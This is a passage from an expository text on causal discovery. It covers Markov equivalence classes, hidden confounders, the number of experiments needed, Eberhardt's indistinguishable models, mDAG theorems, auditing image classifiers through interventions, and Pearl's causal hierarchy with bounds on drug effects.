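| Three | 6 | 1 with six graphs |

The classes of three each contain two chains and a common-cause graph, as in the coin example. When all three variables are linked to each other, no variable has two causes that are unlinked to each other, so there are no colliders and observation cannot determine the direction of any link. The same is true for any number of variables n when every pair is linked. Each way of ordering the variables from first to last then gives a different graph, and all n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 of these graphs are equivalent. This is the largest possible class, and with ten variables it has 3,628,800 members.

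Psychologists often use a *mediation model*, in which X affects Y both directly and through a third variable, M. Cintron and Thoemmes, in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* (2026), give an example in which the correlation is 0.10 between X and M, 0.74 between X and Y, and 0.47 between M and Y. Assuming that M affects Y, the indirect effect of X on Y through M is only 0.04. If that arrow is reversed, the indirect effect of X on M through Y is 0.65. Both models fit the correlations perfectly. Journal reviewers sometimes ask researchers to rerun a model with an arrow reversed to see which version has the larger indirect effect, but the size of the effect doesn't show which version is true.

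Most classes are far smaller than n!. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, wrote a program to count them. For ten variables, it ran for about 2,250 hours and found roughly a billion billion classes, averaging 3.7 graphs each. More than a quarter of the classes contained only one graph. The share of *graphs* that are alone in their class is lower, because a large class contributes many graphs to the total. Bertran Steinsky calculated that this share approaches about one in fourteen as the number of variables grows.

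In *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, Schmid and Sly (2022) proved that the expected size of a random graph's Markov equivalence class stays below a fixed limit however many variables there are. This is more reassuring than a small average over classes, because a random graph is more likely to come from a large class than a small one. On three variables, for example, the average class has 2.3 members, but a random graph's class has 3.2 on average.

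### Sparse graphs, hidden causes and loops

These results treat every graph as equally likely, and most graphs on many variables are dense. In a typical graph on 100 variables, each variable is directly linked to about 50 others. Few researchers expect the causes of heart disease or poverty to be so densely linked. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the classes are much larger for sparse graphs, in which each variable has only a few links.

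Their proof starts from a fact about single arrows. Reversing an arrow from V to W gives an equivalent graph exactly when the direct causes of W are V and the direct causes of V. This is rare in a dense graph. In a sparse graph, many arrows run from a variable with no causes to a variable with no other cause, and each of these is reversible. If k of these arrows share no variables, reversing any selection of them gives an equivalent graph, so the class has at least 2ᵏ members, which is more than a million when k is 20.

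Jahn and colleagues showed that a large, sparse random graph almost certainly contains many separate arrows of this kind. If the average number of links per variable stays constant as n grows, the expected size of the class is at least

2^(c · n / (log n)²)

for some constant c, which is nearly exponential growth. This is less hopeless than it sounds. If a million graphs differ only in the direction of twenty arrows, the researcher has twenty questions to answer, and knowing which variable comes first in time would answer each of them.

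Hidden common causes make the problem worse, because observation may then fail to reveal even which variables are directly linked. Suppose that neglect leads to gaming, that gaming leads to aggression, and that temperament, which nobody has measured, affects both gaming and aggression. Neglect and aggression will correlate whether or not neglect also affects aggression directly. Comparing children who play the same amount doesn't settle the question, because gaming is a common effect of neglect and temperament. Among heavy players, those who are not neglected are more likely to be playing because of their temperament, which also affects how aggressive they are. Neglect and aggression therefore still correlate within this group, even if neglect has no direct effect on aggression.

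Jahn and colleagues proved that if every graph with hidden common causes is equally likely, the expected class size grows at least as fast as 2^(cn²) for some constant c. They also proved exponential growth for graphs with feedback loops, because observations do not determine which way a loop runs. If A affects B, B affects C and C affects A, and an outside cause W affects B, the same independences hold when the loop runs the other way and W affects A instead. A graph with k separate loops, each with at least three variables, therefore belongs to a class of at least 2ᵏ equivalent graphs.

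Real causal relations may not resemble these random graphs. In the calculation for hidden common causes, for instance, about half of all pairs of variables share one. The proofs also concern large numbers of variables, and Jahn and colleagues call for calculations on smaller graphs.

Hidden causes matter even with three variables. Cintron and Thoemmes count 109 graphs that fit a mediation model if any pair of variables may have a hidden common cause, compared with six if there are no hidden causes. Randomising X would reduce the 109 to five. They also examine a published study of whether people with denser taste papillae (the small bumps that carry taste buds) are more easily disgusted and therefore more politically conservative. Politics might affect papilla density, since genes account for only about 40% of the differences in density and the rest depends on habits such as smoking and drinking,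 which may well be related to politics. Cintron and Thoemmes conclude that none of the 109 graphs can be ruled out. The researchers who ran the study had also warned against interpreting it causally.

### Studies that each measure a part

The Verma–Pearl theorem assumes that a researcher has measured all the variables in the same people. This rarely happens on a large topic. No study of heart disease measures everything that might affect it, because tests cost money and need specialists, and because a few details such as birth date, sex and home town can identify a participant. Researchers instead combine many smaller studies that share some of their variables.

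Mayo-Wilson shows that several studies, each measuring only some of the variables, can leave open a causal question that a single study of all the variables would settle. Suppose that intelligence affects college admission only by improving a student's grades and test scores. Four studies each measure three of the four variables. In the study without test scores, intelligence still predicts admission among students with equal grades, because it also affects admission through test scores. In the study without grades, it still predicts admission among students with equal test scores. Each of the other two studies leaves out either intelligence or admission. Researchers would get the same four results if intelligence also affected admission directly, for instance through an interview. To rule that out, they would have to compare students with the same grades *and* the same test scores, which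 requires measuring all four variables in one study. Repeating the four studies or adding more students to them would not help.

Mayo-Wilson's *The Problem of Piecemeal Induction* discusses a similar problem in a medical case from the philosopher David Danks. Three studies of the causes of blood oxygen levels in intensive care measure different sets of variables. Danks used the case as grounds for optimism, since the combined studies can show that two variables have no causal connection even though no study measured both. But Mayo-Wilson found that the combined studies are consistent with at least four causal graphs, which differ in what directly affects the ventilation of the lung's air sacs and which a joint study could distinguish.

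How much is lost depends on the size of the studies and on how complicated the truth is. If every possible study short of the full one is available, two graphs that remain tied can each have at most one link that the other lacks. Smaller studies can lose far more. When nobody can measure more than k of n variables at a time, there are tied graphs of which one has

(n − k + 1)(n − k) / 2

more links than the other. With ten variables and studies of four, that is 21 links out of a possible 45. On the other hand, nothing is lost if the true graph has fewer than 2k − 2 links. For studies of three variables the limit is four, and the admission example has exactly four. Sparse graphs are therefore easier to piece together from small studies, although a joint study of them tends to leave more directions open.

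If all graphs are equally likely and studies can't exceed some fixed size, the proportion of graphs about which these studies lose information approaches 100% as the number of variables grows. Mayo-Wilson warns against reading too much into this, because researchers seldom consider all graphs equally likely and nobody knows how quickly the proportion rises.

Mayo-Wilson proves that funding bodies can't, in general, choose the most informative series of small studies in advance. Given two different series, each can usually tell apart a pair of causal graphs that the other can't, so which series is better depends on the graph the studies are meant to discover.

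### Finding the direction from the noise

Equivalent graphs fit all possible data equally well only if each may use whatever probabilities it needs. A researcher who is prepared to restrict the probabilities can sometimes break the tie. The best-known restriction is to assume that effects are linear, so that if X causes Y,

Y = bX + E,

where b is the strength of the effect and E is the *noise*, meaning everything else that affects Y. If there is no hidden common cause, E is independent of X.

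Assuming that Y equals a multiple of X plus noise E that is independent of X is not enough to determine the causal direction if X and E are both Gaussian (their values follow a bell curve). In that case, X also equals a multiple of Y plus noise that is independent of Y, so both equations fit equally well. But Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, showed that only one causal graph fits if the noise is not Gaussian.

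Their theorem concerns continuous quantities, but coin flips are enough to show why it works. Let X and E be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + E, so that Y is −2, 0 or 2. A researcher who correctly thinks that X causes Y subtracts X from Y and is left with E, which is independent of X. A researcher who thinks that Y causes X looks for the line that best predicts X from Y, which is X = Y/2. This prediction is exactly right when Y is −2 or 2, but too high or too low by 1 when Y is 0. The errors do not correlate with Y, but their size depends on Y, so they can't be the independent noise that the backward model requires.

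With more variables, each one is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise. Solving the equations together expresses every variable as a mixture of the noise terms alone. Independent component analysis, a standard technique, can recover this mixture if the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, but it does not identify which term belongs to which variable. Because the graph has no loops, only one way of matching terms to variables works. The result is a single graph with a strength for every arrow, and the method does not require faithfulness.

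Nonlinear effects can also reveal which variable is the cause. According to *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, if an effect equals some function of its cause plus independent Gaussian noise, a model of the same form fits in the reverse direction only when the function is linear. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) lists four families of models, including these two, in which observations are known to identify a single causal graph.

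In practice, the method needs a lot of data. Shimizu and colleagues tested it on simulated data that met all their assumptions. With ten variables and 1,000 observations, it detected 81% of the true arrows and added arrows in 22% of the places where there were none. With 10,000 observations, the figures were 94% and 10%. *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) points out that real noise may be non-Gaussian even when researchers can't detect that it is.

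With real data, researchers can support the assumptions partly by testing them. A hidden common cause, for example, makes the noise terms depend on one another, which may show up as a poor fit. But a poor fit does not show which assumption is wrong, so Duhem's problem returns. A good fit does not prove the assumptions either. Shimizu and colleagues write that observations cannot completely confirm them and that only controlled experiments can verify a causal model. They recommend using the method to make educated guesses that experiments can then check. They also expect that only contrived data would make it go badly wrong. This seems too optimistic, since hidden common causes and slightly curved effects are common, and a modest sample may not reveal either.

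The philosopher James Woodward thinks that methods of this kind succeed because of facts about the world. In *Flagpoles anyone?* (2022), he discusses a flagpole's height, the sun's angle and the length of the pole's shadow. Any two of these determine the third, yet people are sure that the height and the angle cause the shadow. Woodward suggests that the height and the angle vary independently of each other, whereas the shadow varies with both. He believes that many systems have such independent causes but that nothing guarantees it. Elliott and Lange reply in *Mandando un globo sonda* that any connection between statistical independence and causal direction is "contingent, at best", and that causal direction does not seem to depend on such statistics at all.

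The two sides disagree about what causal direction is, but both accept that the connection could fail. Anyone who relies on it to choose a graph therefore needs evidence that it holds for that kind of system. That evidence has to come from similar systems where people already know the direction, either because one event happened first or because someone has done the experiment.

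## What experiments rule out and what survives them

The graphs X → Y → Z, Z → Y → X and X ← Y → Z fit the same observations of the three coins, but one experiment on Y would distinguish them. Setting Y by a separate coin toss removes any arrow into Y, so a coin that matched Y 80% of the time only because it influenced Y would then match it half the time.

| True graph | X matches Y | Z matches Y |
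|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 50% | 80% |
| Z → Y → X | 80% | 50% |
| X ← Y → Z | 80% | 80% |

The gap between 50% and 80% is so wide that a hundred rounds would usually be enough.

### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments guarantee finding the causal graph for N variables. They assumed faithfulness, no causal loops, no hidden common causes, no selection bias, and enough data to know every independence for certain. They counted passive observation as an experiment that sets no variables.

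Their calculation starts from what an experiment can reveal about one pair of variables, V and W:

- If the researcher sets only V, a correlation that persists whatever else she holds constant shows that V directly causes W. If there is no such correlation, either W causes V or the two have no direct link.
- If she sets neither, she learns whether they have a direct link, but perhaps not its direction.
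- If she sets both, she learns nothing about the link between them.

To determine how two variables are causally related, an experimenter has to set only one of them in one experiment. In another, she has to set only the other or leave both as they are.

With one variable set per experiment, N − 1 experiments are enough for any graph on three or more variables, and some graphs require that many. Setting several variables at once, each by its own coin toss, is much faster. Suppose a researcher labels eight variables in binary from 000 to 111. She randomises the four whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, the four whose second digit is 1 in the second, and the four whose third digit is 1 in the third. Any two labels differ in some digit, so in at least one experiment she sets one of the two variables and not the other. But she sets variable 111 in all three experiments, so she needs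 a fourth round, in which she only observes, to see what normally affects it. Setting one variable at a time would take seven rounds.

In general, the number is log₂N, rounded down, plus one. For 100 variables that is seven experiments instead of 99, and for 1,000 it is ten instead of 999. If a laboratory can set at most k variables at once, and k is less than half of N, the number is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂k,

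rounded up where necessary. Sixteen variables then take seven experiments if the laboratory can set four at a time.

These numbers are for the worst case, in which every pair of variables has a direct link and the researcher sets the variables in the least helpful order. Many graphs require fewer experiments because their colliders reveal some of the directions without one. The assumption of no hidden common causes is harder to accept. Fisher's original reason for randomising was that it works even when nobody knows what else affects the treatment, so it is odd for a theory of experiments to start by assuming this knowledge.

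### A direct effect that takes two interventions to find

Eberhardt (2013) dropped that assumption in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*. In his example, x affects y and y affects z. A hidden cause u affects both x and z, and another hidden cause v affects both y and z. The question is whether x also affects z directly. Here x could be heavy gaming, y poor sleep, z aggression, u neglect and v anxiety. A researcher who can measure only gaming, sleep and aggression wants to know whether gaming makes children aggressive only by worsening their sleep.

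If the researcher only observes, each pair of variables among gaming, sleep and aggression correlates, even when she holds the third constant. Setting only the amount of gaming isn't enough, because gaming and aggression will still correlate through gaming's effect on sleep. Comparing only children who sleep badly doesn't solve this, because poor sleep is a common effect of gaming and anxiety, so the comparison makes those two correlate. If she sets only sleep, gaming and aggression still correlate because neglect causes both. If she sets aggression, she removes any effect gaming has on it, which is what she is looking for. She has to set both gaming and sleep in the same experiment and see whether aggression changes with gaming.

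This argument concerns only which variables are independent. A researcher also knows the exact probabilities, but even these may not distinguish the graphs. Eberhardt shows this with two models that specify every probability, PM1 and PM2. He adapted them from earlier work with Antti Hyttinen and Patrik Hoyer. Every variable is 0 or 1, and u and v each equal 1 with probability 1/2.

PM2 has no arrow from x to z. In this model, x is 1 with probability 0.8 if u is 1 and 0.2 otherwise. y is 1 with probability 0.8 if x or v is 1, and 0.2 if neither is. z is 1 with probability 0.8 if at least one of u, v and y is 1, and 0.2 if none is. PM1 differs only when x is 0 and y is 1. In those cases, the probability that z is 1 is always 0.80 in PM2, but takes the four values in the second column below in PM1. The other columns give the share of these cases with each combination of hidden causes, which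 depends on what the researcher has set.

| Hidden causes | Probability that z = 1 in PM1 | Share when watching | Share when setting x | Share when setting y | Share when setting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 0.84 | 16% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| u = 1, v = 0 | 0.64 | 4% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| u = 0, v = 1 | 0.79 | 64% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| u = 0, v = 0 | 0.84 | 16% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
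| Average for z | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.7775 |

The shares differ because x and y carry information about the hidden causes unless the researcher has set them. For instance, few children who happen to be light players suffer neglect, but if a coin toss decides who plays, half of the light players do. Eberhardt chose the four probabilities to average 0.80 under the first three sets of shares but not under the last.

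The two models therefore predict the same results for observation and for every experiment that sets one variable, however large the sample. An experiment that sets both x and y can distinguish them in principle. When y is set to 1, the probability that z = 1 is 0.80 in PM2 whatever x is, but in PM1 it is 0.80 if x is 1 and 0.7775 if x is 0. This difference is so small that a study would need about 5,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

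In both PM1 and PM2, x causes z, and setting x to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that z is 1 from 0.68 to 0.77. An ordinary randomised trial would detect this effect and show that it is causal. The models differ on whether all of the effect goes through y. The trial could not settle that question, which matters to anyone who hopes to prevent aggression by improving children's sleep.

Eberhardt also proved that hidden causes make the general problem much harder. If any pair of variables may have a hidden common cause, a researcher studying N variables may need N experiments, one of which has to set N − 1 variables at once, another at least N − 2, and so on. Ten variables may therefore require ten experiments, including one that sets nine variables at once, compared with four if there are no hidden causes. Nobody can randomise nine features of a child's life, although biologists can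 sometimes suppress several genes in one experiment.

*Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) shows that with hidden causes and a selected sample, N − 1 single-variable interventions may no longer be enough to identify its target graph, but N are. This target is more modest because, given Eberhardt's example, a graph that single-variable interventions can identify cannot record every direct effect.

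### An arrow that no experiment on the measured variables reveals

Eberhardt's PM3 has the same graph as PM1, with an arrow from x to z. It differs from PM2 only when x and y are both 1. The table gives the probability that z is 1 in PM3 when y is 1.

| Hidden causes | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| u = 1, v = 0 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| u = 0, v = 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| u = 0, v = 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
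| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Changing x from 0 to 1 raises the probability in two of the hidden groups and lowers it in the other two. For instance, it rises from 0.80 to 0.90 when u and v are both 0. But an experimenter who sets x and y sees only the average, which stays at 0.80.

Observation and single-variable experiments do not reveal the effect either. Observing x changes the proportion of cases in which u is 1, but the probabilities average 0.80 whether u is 1 (0.825 and 0.775) or 0 (0.70 and 0.90). These averages would shift only if one value of v became more common. Selecting cases in which y is 1 does not cause this, because y does not depend on v when x is 1. PM2 and PM3 therefore predict the same results for every experiment on x, y and z. A researcher who could also set u and v would see the effect.

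Once the experimenter has set x and y, the direct arrow is the only route left from x to z, so this failure of faithfulness differs from the familiar kind in which two causal routes cancel, as when gaming makes a child more aggressive but takes time away from the playground. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* explains the averaging with a simpler model, in which r is 1 with probability 0.8 if s and a hidden variable w differ, and 0.2 if they are equal. If w is 1 exactly half the time, r is 1 half the time whether s is 0 or 1, so no experiment on s and r can reveal that s affects r. If w were 1 in 60% of cases, changing s from 0 to 1 would lower the probability that r is 1 from 0.56 to 0.44.

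PM3 is awkward for the *interventionist* account of causation set out in Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, causes are roughly things that one could change in order to change something else. Woodward calls x a direct cause of z, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on x would change z or its probability while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed.

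In PM3, x is therefore not a direct cause of z relative to the set {x, y, z}, but it is one relative to {x, y, z, u, v}. This is consistent with Woodward's definition, which he deliberately made relative to a set of variables. Adding sleep to a graph of gaming and aggression can also change gaming from a direct cause of aggression to an indirect one, but sleep lies on the route between them. In PM3, adding u and v makes x a direct cause of z even though neither variable lies on a route from x to z.

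An interventionist can accept this on practical grounds. If no intervention on the measured variables makes any difference, an arrow from x to z is useless to someone who can act only on those variables. Eberhardt objects by appealing to *soft* interventions, which change a variable while leaving its usual causes in effect, as a $5,000 bonus changes people's incomes without fully determining them. He constructs another pair of models that no ordinary intervention on x, y and z can distinguish. A soft intervention on y would distinguish them if it raised the probability that y is 1 from 0.80 to 0.85 only when x and v are both 1. A researcher could then detect a direct cause that does not count as one under Woodward's definition.

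The objection succeeds against the definition but is weaker in practice. The nudge would have to work differently depending on v, which nobody has measured, and it would change the observed probability of z by only about 0.002. Few experimenters could carry out such an intervention or detect its result.

Another reply is to strengthen faithfulness so that it also applies to the results of interventions, which would rule out models like PM3. Eberhardt shows that the exact balance in PM3, like the exact cancelling of two routes, has probability zero, though a near-balance could still produce misleading results in a study of realistic size. The reply also gives up part of the appeal of Woodward's account, which did not seem to depend on faithfulness. Faithfulness fails for many systems in which causes determine their effects exactly. Eberhardt concludes that interventionists cannot keep the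 simple definition without relying on such assumptions.

### What linearity adds

If every effect is linear, single-variable experiments are enough even with hidden causes. Suppose that raising x by one unit adds a to y, that raising y by one unit adds b to z, and that the direct effect of x on z is c. Setting y and watching z gives b. Setting x and watching y gives a. Setting x and watching z gives the total effect,

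total = a · b + c,

so c is the total minus a · b. If a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and the total effect is 0.5, then c is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the arrow from x to z exists. Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines proved in 2010 that single-variable experiments can identify any linear model in this way. Their proof allows hidden causes and feedback loops and does not assume faithfulness.

Linearity is a powerful assumption because it fixes the size of an effect regardless of anything else. One more unit of x changes z by the same amount in every hidden group, so x cannot help some groups and harm others, as it does in PM3. This is also a reason for caution, because researchers often do not know whether an effect differs between unmeasured groups, and assuming linearity settles the question without evidence. Researchers can partly test the assumption, for instance by checking whether the tenth hour of gaming has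 the same effect as the first, but such a test will not detect every way in which hidden causes change an effect.

Eberhardt thinks these results undermine the idea that randomised trials are a gold standard on their own. He is right about questions of which routes an effect takes, since the answers depend on assumptions as well as experiments. But his examples do not show that trials are unreliable for finding out whether a treatment has an average effect. He also says it is unclear how common cases like PM1 and PM2 are, and that they may be quite rare.

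### Causal structures that no experiment can separate

In *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) determined which causal graphs remain indistinguishable under the most informative experiments possible on the measured variables. In these experiments, the researcher records the value each variable would have had, then sets it to a value she chooses. In a drug trial, for example, doctors could ask each patient whether they would take the drug, then toss a coin to decide whether they get it. The doctors could then compare the drug's effects on patients who would have taken it and patients who would not.

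The theorem uses a simplified graph that Robin Evans introduced in 2016, the *marginalised causal graph* or mDAG. To construct it, one removes unnecessary detail about the hidden variables in two steps:

1. If a hidden variable has causes, draw an arrow from each of them to each of its effects, and delete the arrows into the hidden variable.
2. Delete any hidden variable that affects only one other variable, or whose effects all share another hidden cause anyway.

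A causal graph's mDAG consists of the arrows between measured variables and a list of which groups of measured variables share a hidden cause. Ansanelli and colleagues proved that experiments on the measured variables can distinguish two graphs if and only if their mDAGs differ.

Suppose gaming makes children used to violence, which makes them aggressive, and nobody measures how used to violence they are. The first step draws an arrow from gaming to aggression, and the second deletes the hidden variable. The result is the same as if gaming affected aggression directly, so no experiment on gaming and aggression alone could reveal the intermediate variable. Such an experiment also couldn't show whether neglect itself had a hidden cause, such as poverty, that affected the children in no other way. These limits are mild because they leave uncertain only how the hidden part of the system works,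 not what would happen if somebody changed a measured variable.

Experiments can reveal a lot about hidden causes. Suppose three variables a, b and c each behave like a fair coin and always match. A single hidden cause could determine all three. Alternatively, one hidden cause could affect a and c, another could affect b and c, and a could affect b. This second explanation works if a and c copy the hidden cause they share and b copies a.

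Now suppose that when the experimenter sets a, the variables b and c still match each other but do not change with a. A single hidden cause that all three had copied would explain this. Two separate hidden causes, one shared by a and c and the other by b and c, could produce either this result or the match between a and c before the experiment, but not both. If b and c match because they copy the cause they share, then c does not depend on the cause it shares with a, so a and c would not have matched before the experiment.

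Evans considered the results of each experiment separately and concluded that some graphs with different mDAGs were indistinguishable. Ansanelli and colleagues point out that the same causes must explain all the results together. Evans later co-wrote a paper that accepts and extends their theorem.

The experiments can also be simpler than those in the drug example. It is enough to set some variables and observe the rest, as long as the researcher does this for every possible selection of variables. Each variable need only be set to one value, which matters where ethics permits change in only one direction. Researchers may ask people to stop smoking, for example, but not to start. Even so, ten variables require 1,024 selections, including the one where the researcher only observes. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the order in which the measured variables occur. It describes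 the limits of what experiments could show, not a practical research programme.

### Reconciling the theorem with PM3

PM2 and PM3 predict the same results for every experiment on x, y and z. This may seem to contradict the theorem, because the graph of PM3 has an arrow from x to z that the graph of PM2 lacks. The two graphs therefore have different mDAGs, and experiments should be able to separate them. Recording the natural values of x and y before setting them would not help either, because the probabilities in PM3 still average to 0.80 for each value of u.

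Ansanelli and colleagues compare graphs, whereas PM2 and PM3 are graphs with particular probabilities attached. They count two graphs as equivalent if each can produce every set of results that the other can, given a free choice of probabilities. The graph with the arrow can produce the results of PM1, in which z changes with x while y stays fixed. The graph without the arrow cannot, whatever its probabilities, so the two graphs are distinguishable in the theorem's sense. But some models with the arrow, including PM3, produce results that do not reveal it.

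Ansanelli and colleagues also proved that adding an arrow never reduces the results a graph can produce, so the graph with the arrow from x to z can produce everything the graph without it can. If z changes with x while the experimenter holds y fixed, the arrow exists. If z does not change, the simplest explanation is that there is no arrow, but there could still be one whose effects average out. Experiments can therefore establish a direct effect, but ruling one out requires a further assumption such as faithfulness or linearity.

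*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to samples that exclude some people. Among hospital patients, for example, obesity and mortality may be negatively correlated even if they are positively correlated in the whole population, since a thin patient may be thin because of a serious illness. Selection of this kind can be indistinguishable from a hidden common cause in observational data, but an experiment can tell them apart.

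Suppose that v and u are independent fair coins and that a case enters the sample only if they match. If the experimenter sets v to 0, u will be 0 in every case that enters the sample, up from half before. If the correlation came from a hidden common cause, setting v would leave u unchanged. In the selected sample, then, u appears to respond to v even though v has no effect on it. The same can happen in a randomised trial if the treatment affects who stays until the end.

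### Running only the experiments that could change the answer

Since a full set of experiments is rarely affordable, researchers have to choose among them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose a procedure for doing this that does not try to identify a single true model. It stops once the remaining models agree about every intervention the researcher cares about. The steps are:

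1. List every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Give each permitted intervention a cost, for instance according to how far it departs from what was observed, and choose a cost limit.
3. Find the cheapest intervention within the limit for which two surviving candidates predict different results.
4. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
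5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no intervention within the limit separates any two survivors.

If the true model was on the list and the measurements are accurate, it will be among the survivors. The survivors all make the same predictions about every intervention within the cost limit, so each of them predicts those interventions correctly, including ones that nobody has carried out. The researcher does not need to know which survivor is true. This guarantee does not extend beyond the cost limit, where the survivors' predictions may still differ.

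A rule of this kind would give sensible results for Eberhardt's models. If PM1 and PM2 were the only candidates and the limit allowed the researcher to set only one variable at a time, she would stop at once, because no permitted experiment could separate them. If the limit allowed two variables, she would set x and y together and, with enough data, discard one of the models. PM2 and PM3 would both survive however high the limit was, but anyone who wanted only to predict the results of experiments on x, y and z could use either.

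Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial neural networks that classify images, which make good test cases because researchers can carry out every permitted intervention and check whether the guarantee holds. Each image contained three handwritten digits: a pointer and one digit on either side of it. A pointer below 5 selected the left digit, and any other pointer selected the right. The correct answer was 1 if the selected digit was 5 or more. In the images available to the auditor, high digits were coloured close to red and low ones close to green, so a network that had learned to use colour would give the same answers as one that had learned to use shape.

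More data of the same kind did not solve this problem. Ordinary networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new images with the usual colours. But when the researchers changed a single digit, the networks failed to give the correct, shape-based answer 26% of the time, because they had learned to read colours.

The researchers then audited 15 networks whose internal workings the candidate models could describe, using ten images for each. An intervention could recolour a digit, at a cost equal to the change in hue, or replace it with a digit of the other size, at a cost of 1. With a cost limit of 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total cost of 4.0. The total cost rose to 5.3 when interventions were chosen at random from those that would separate two candidates, and to 33.9 when they were chosen at random from all permitted interventions.

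The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images. In all 1,728 runs on those images, across the cost limits and methods tested, the surviving models' predictions were correct to within 0.05 for every permitted intervention. For the other 4%, the observations had wrongly excluded the true model from the start, and 12% of the guarantees were false.

The more serious failure came from three further networks. Every candidate model assumed that a certain internal unit passed on the information from the pointer digit, but in these networks the information took another route, and setting that unit changed nothing. When the researchers intervened only on the images, the guarantees were still correct, because the candidates could describe the networks' outward behaviour. But when they also allowed interventions on the internal unit and raised the cost limit to 1, 97% of the runs ended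 with a false guarantee. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about the unit, so testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them.

Duhem argued that eliminating all but one of the explanations on a list does not prove the remaining one, because the true explanation may not be on the list. Running only the experiments on which the candidates disagree is efficient, but it makes this problem worse, because it skips the experiments that could show that all the candidates are wrong in the same way. The researcher then learns that the list was incomplete only if the experiments she does run eliminate every candidate.

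Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend testing randomly chosen interventions after the procedure. Twenty of these exposed 69% of the false guarantees about the internal unit. More random checks are needed when the survivors are wrong less often. To have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 5% of the permitted interventions, a researcher needs about 60 checks. For an error that affects one intervention in a thousand, she needs about 3,000, far more than the 13.6 interventions it took to choose among the candidates.

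## What experiments leave open about individuals and the choice of variables

As in PM3, opposite effects can average out in a drug trial, even one with only two variables. Suppose a coin toss decides which of many thousands of patients take a drug, everyone follows the instructions, and half of each group recovers. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering.

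Patients fall into four types, depending on how they would do with and without the drug. The last two columns show how common each type is under the two explanations.

| Type | With the drug | Without the drug | Drug does nothing | Drug cures half, harms half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers | 50% | 0% |
| Helped | Recovers | Stays ill | 0% | 50% |
| Harmed | Stays ill | Recovers | 0% | 50% |
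| Never recovers | Stays ill | Stays ill | 50% | 0% |

Either way, 50% of patients recover with the drug and 50% recover without it. A bigger trial would not show which possibility is true, because researchers see each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, but not both.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes three levels of causal question. For a drug, they are:

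- *Observation:* are patients who take the drug more likely to recover?
- *Intervention:* how many patients would recover if everyone took it?
- *Counterfactual:* would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it?

The answers can conflict. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) invent a disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure and not to others.

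In this example, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The doctors are choosing well, since 44% survive under their prescriptions, more than in either of those cases. Among the patients who went without the drug, only 2% of those who died would have lived if they had taken it, while 89% of those who survived would have died.

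Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate all these figures because they had invented the mechanism. Researchers usually have only data, and the *causal hierarchy theorem* limits what they can learn from them. A level of question "collapses" into the one below if any two causal systems that agree on every lower-level answer must also agree on every higher-level one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this almost never happens. If somebody drew a causal system at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero. (The theorem covers systems without loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values.)

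Observations never determine how a system would respond to every intervention, because for every system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. In special cases, the results of interventions do determine counterfactuals. If a lamp is on whenever somebody sets the switch to "on" and off whenever somebody sets it to "off", then a lamp that is now on would have been off if somebody had set the switch to "off".

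To prove that such cases are exceptional, Bareinboim and colleagues swap a few hidden responses. In the drug trial, one could pick equal numbers of patients who always recover and patients who never do, and swap only their outcomes with the drug. The drug would then harm the first group and help the second, but the trial would give the same results.

The theorem concerns what data can settle without further assumptions such as faithfulness. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, it does not prove that causal inference is impossible. Data from one level may still limit the possible answers to questions about the next.

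### How many patients a drug helps

Suppose that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. The share who recover *because* of the drug is the share of the "helped" type. If the shares of the four types are a (always recovers), h (helped), k (harmed) and n (never recovers), the trial shows that

a + h = 0.70 and a + k = 0.40.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h = 0.30 + k. The share harmed can't be negative, so the drug helps at least 30%. Everyone who stays ill with the drug is either harmed or never recovers, so k + n = 0.30. The share harmed is therefore at most 30%, and the share helped is at most 60%. Both limits are possible:

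| Type | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 40% | 10% |
| Helped | 30% | 60% |
| Harmed | 0% | 30% |
| Never recovers | 30% | 0% |

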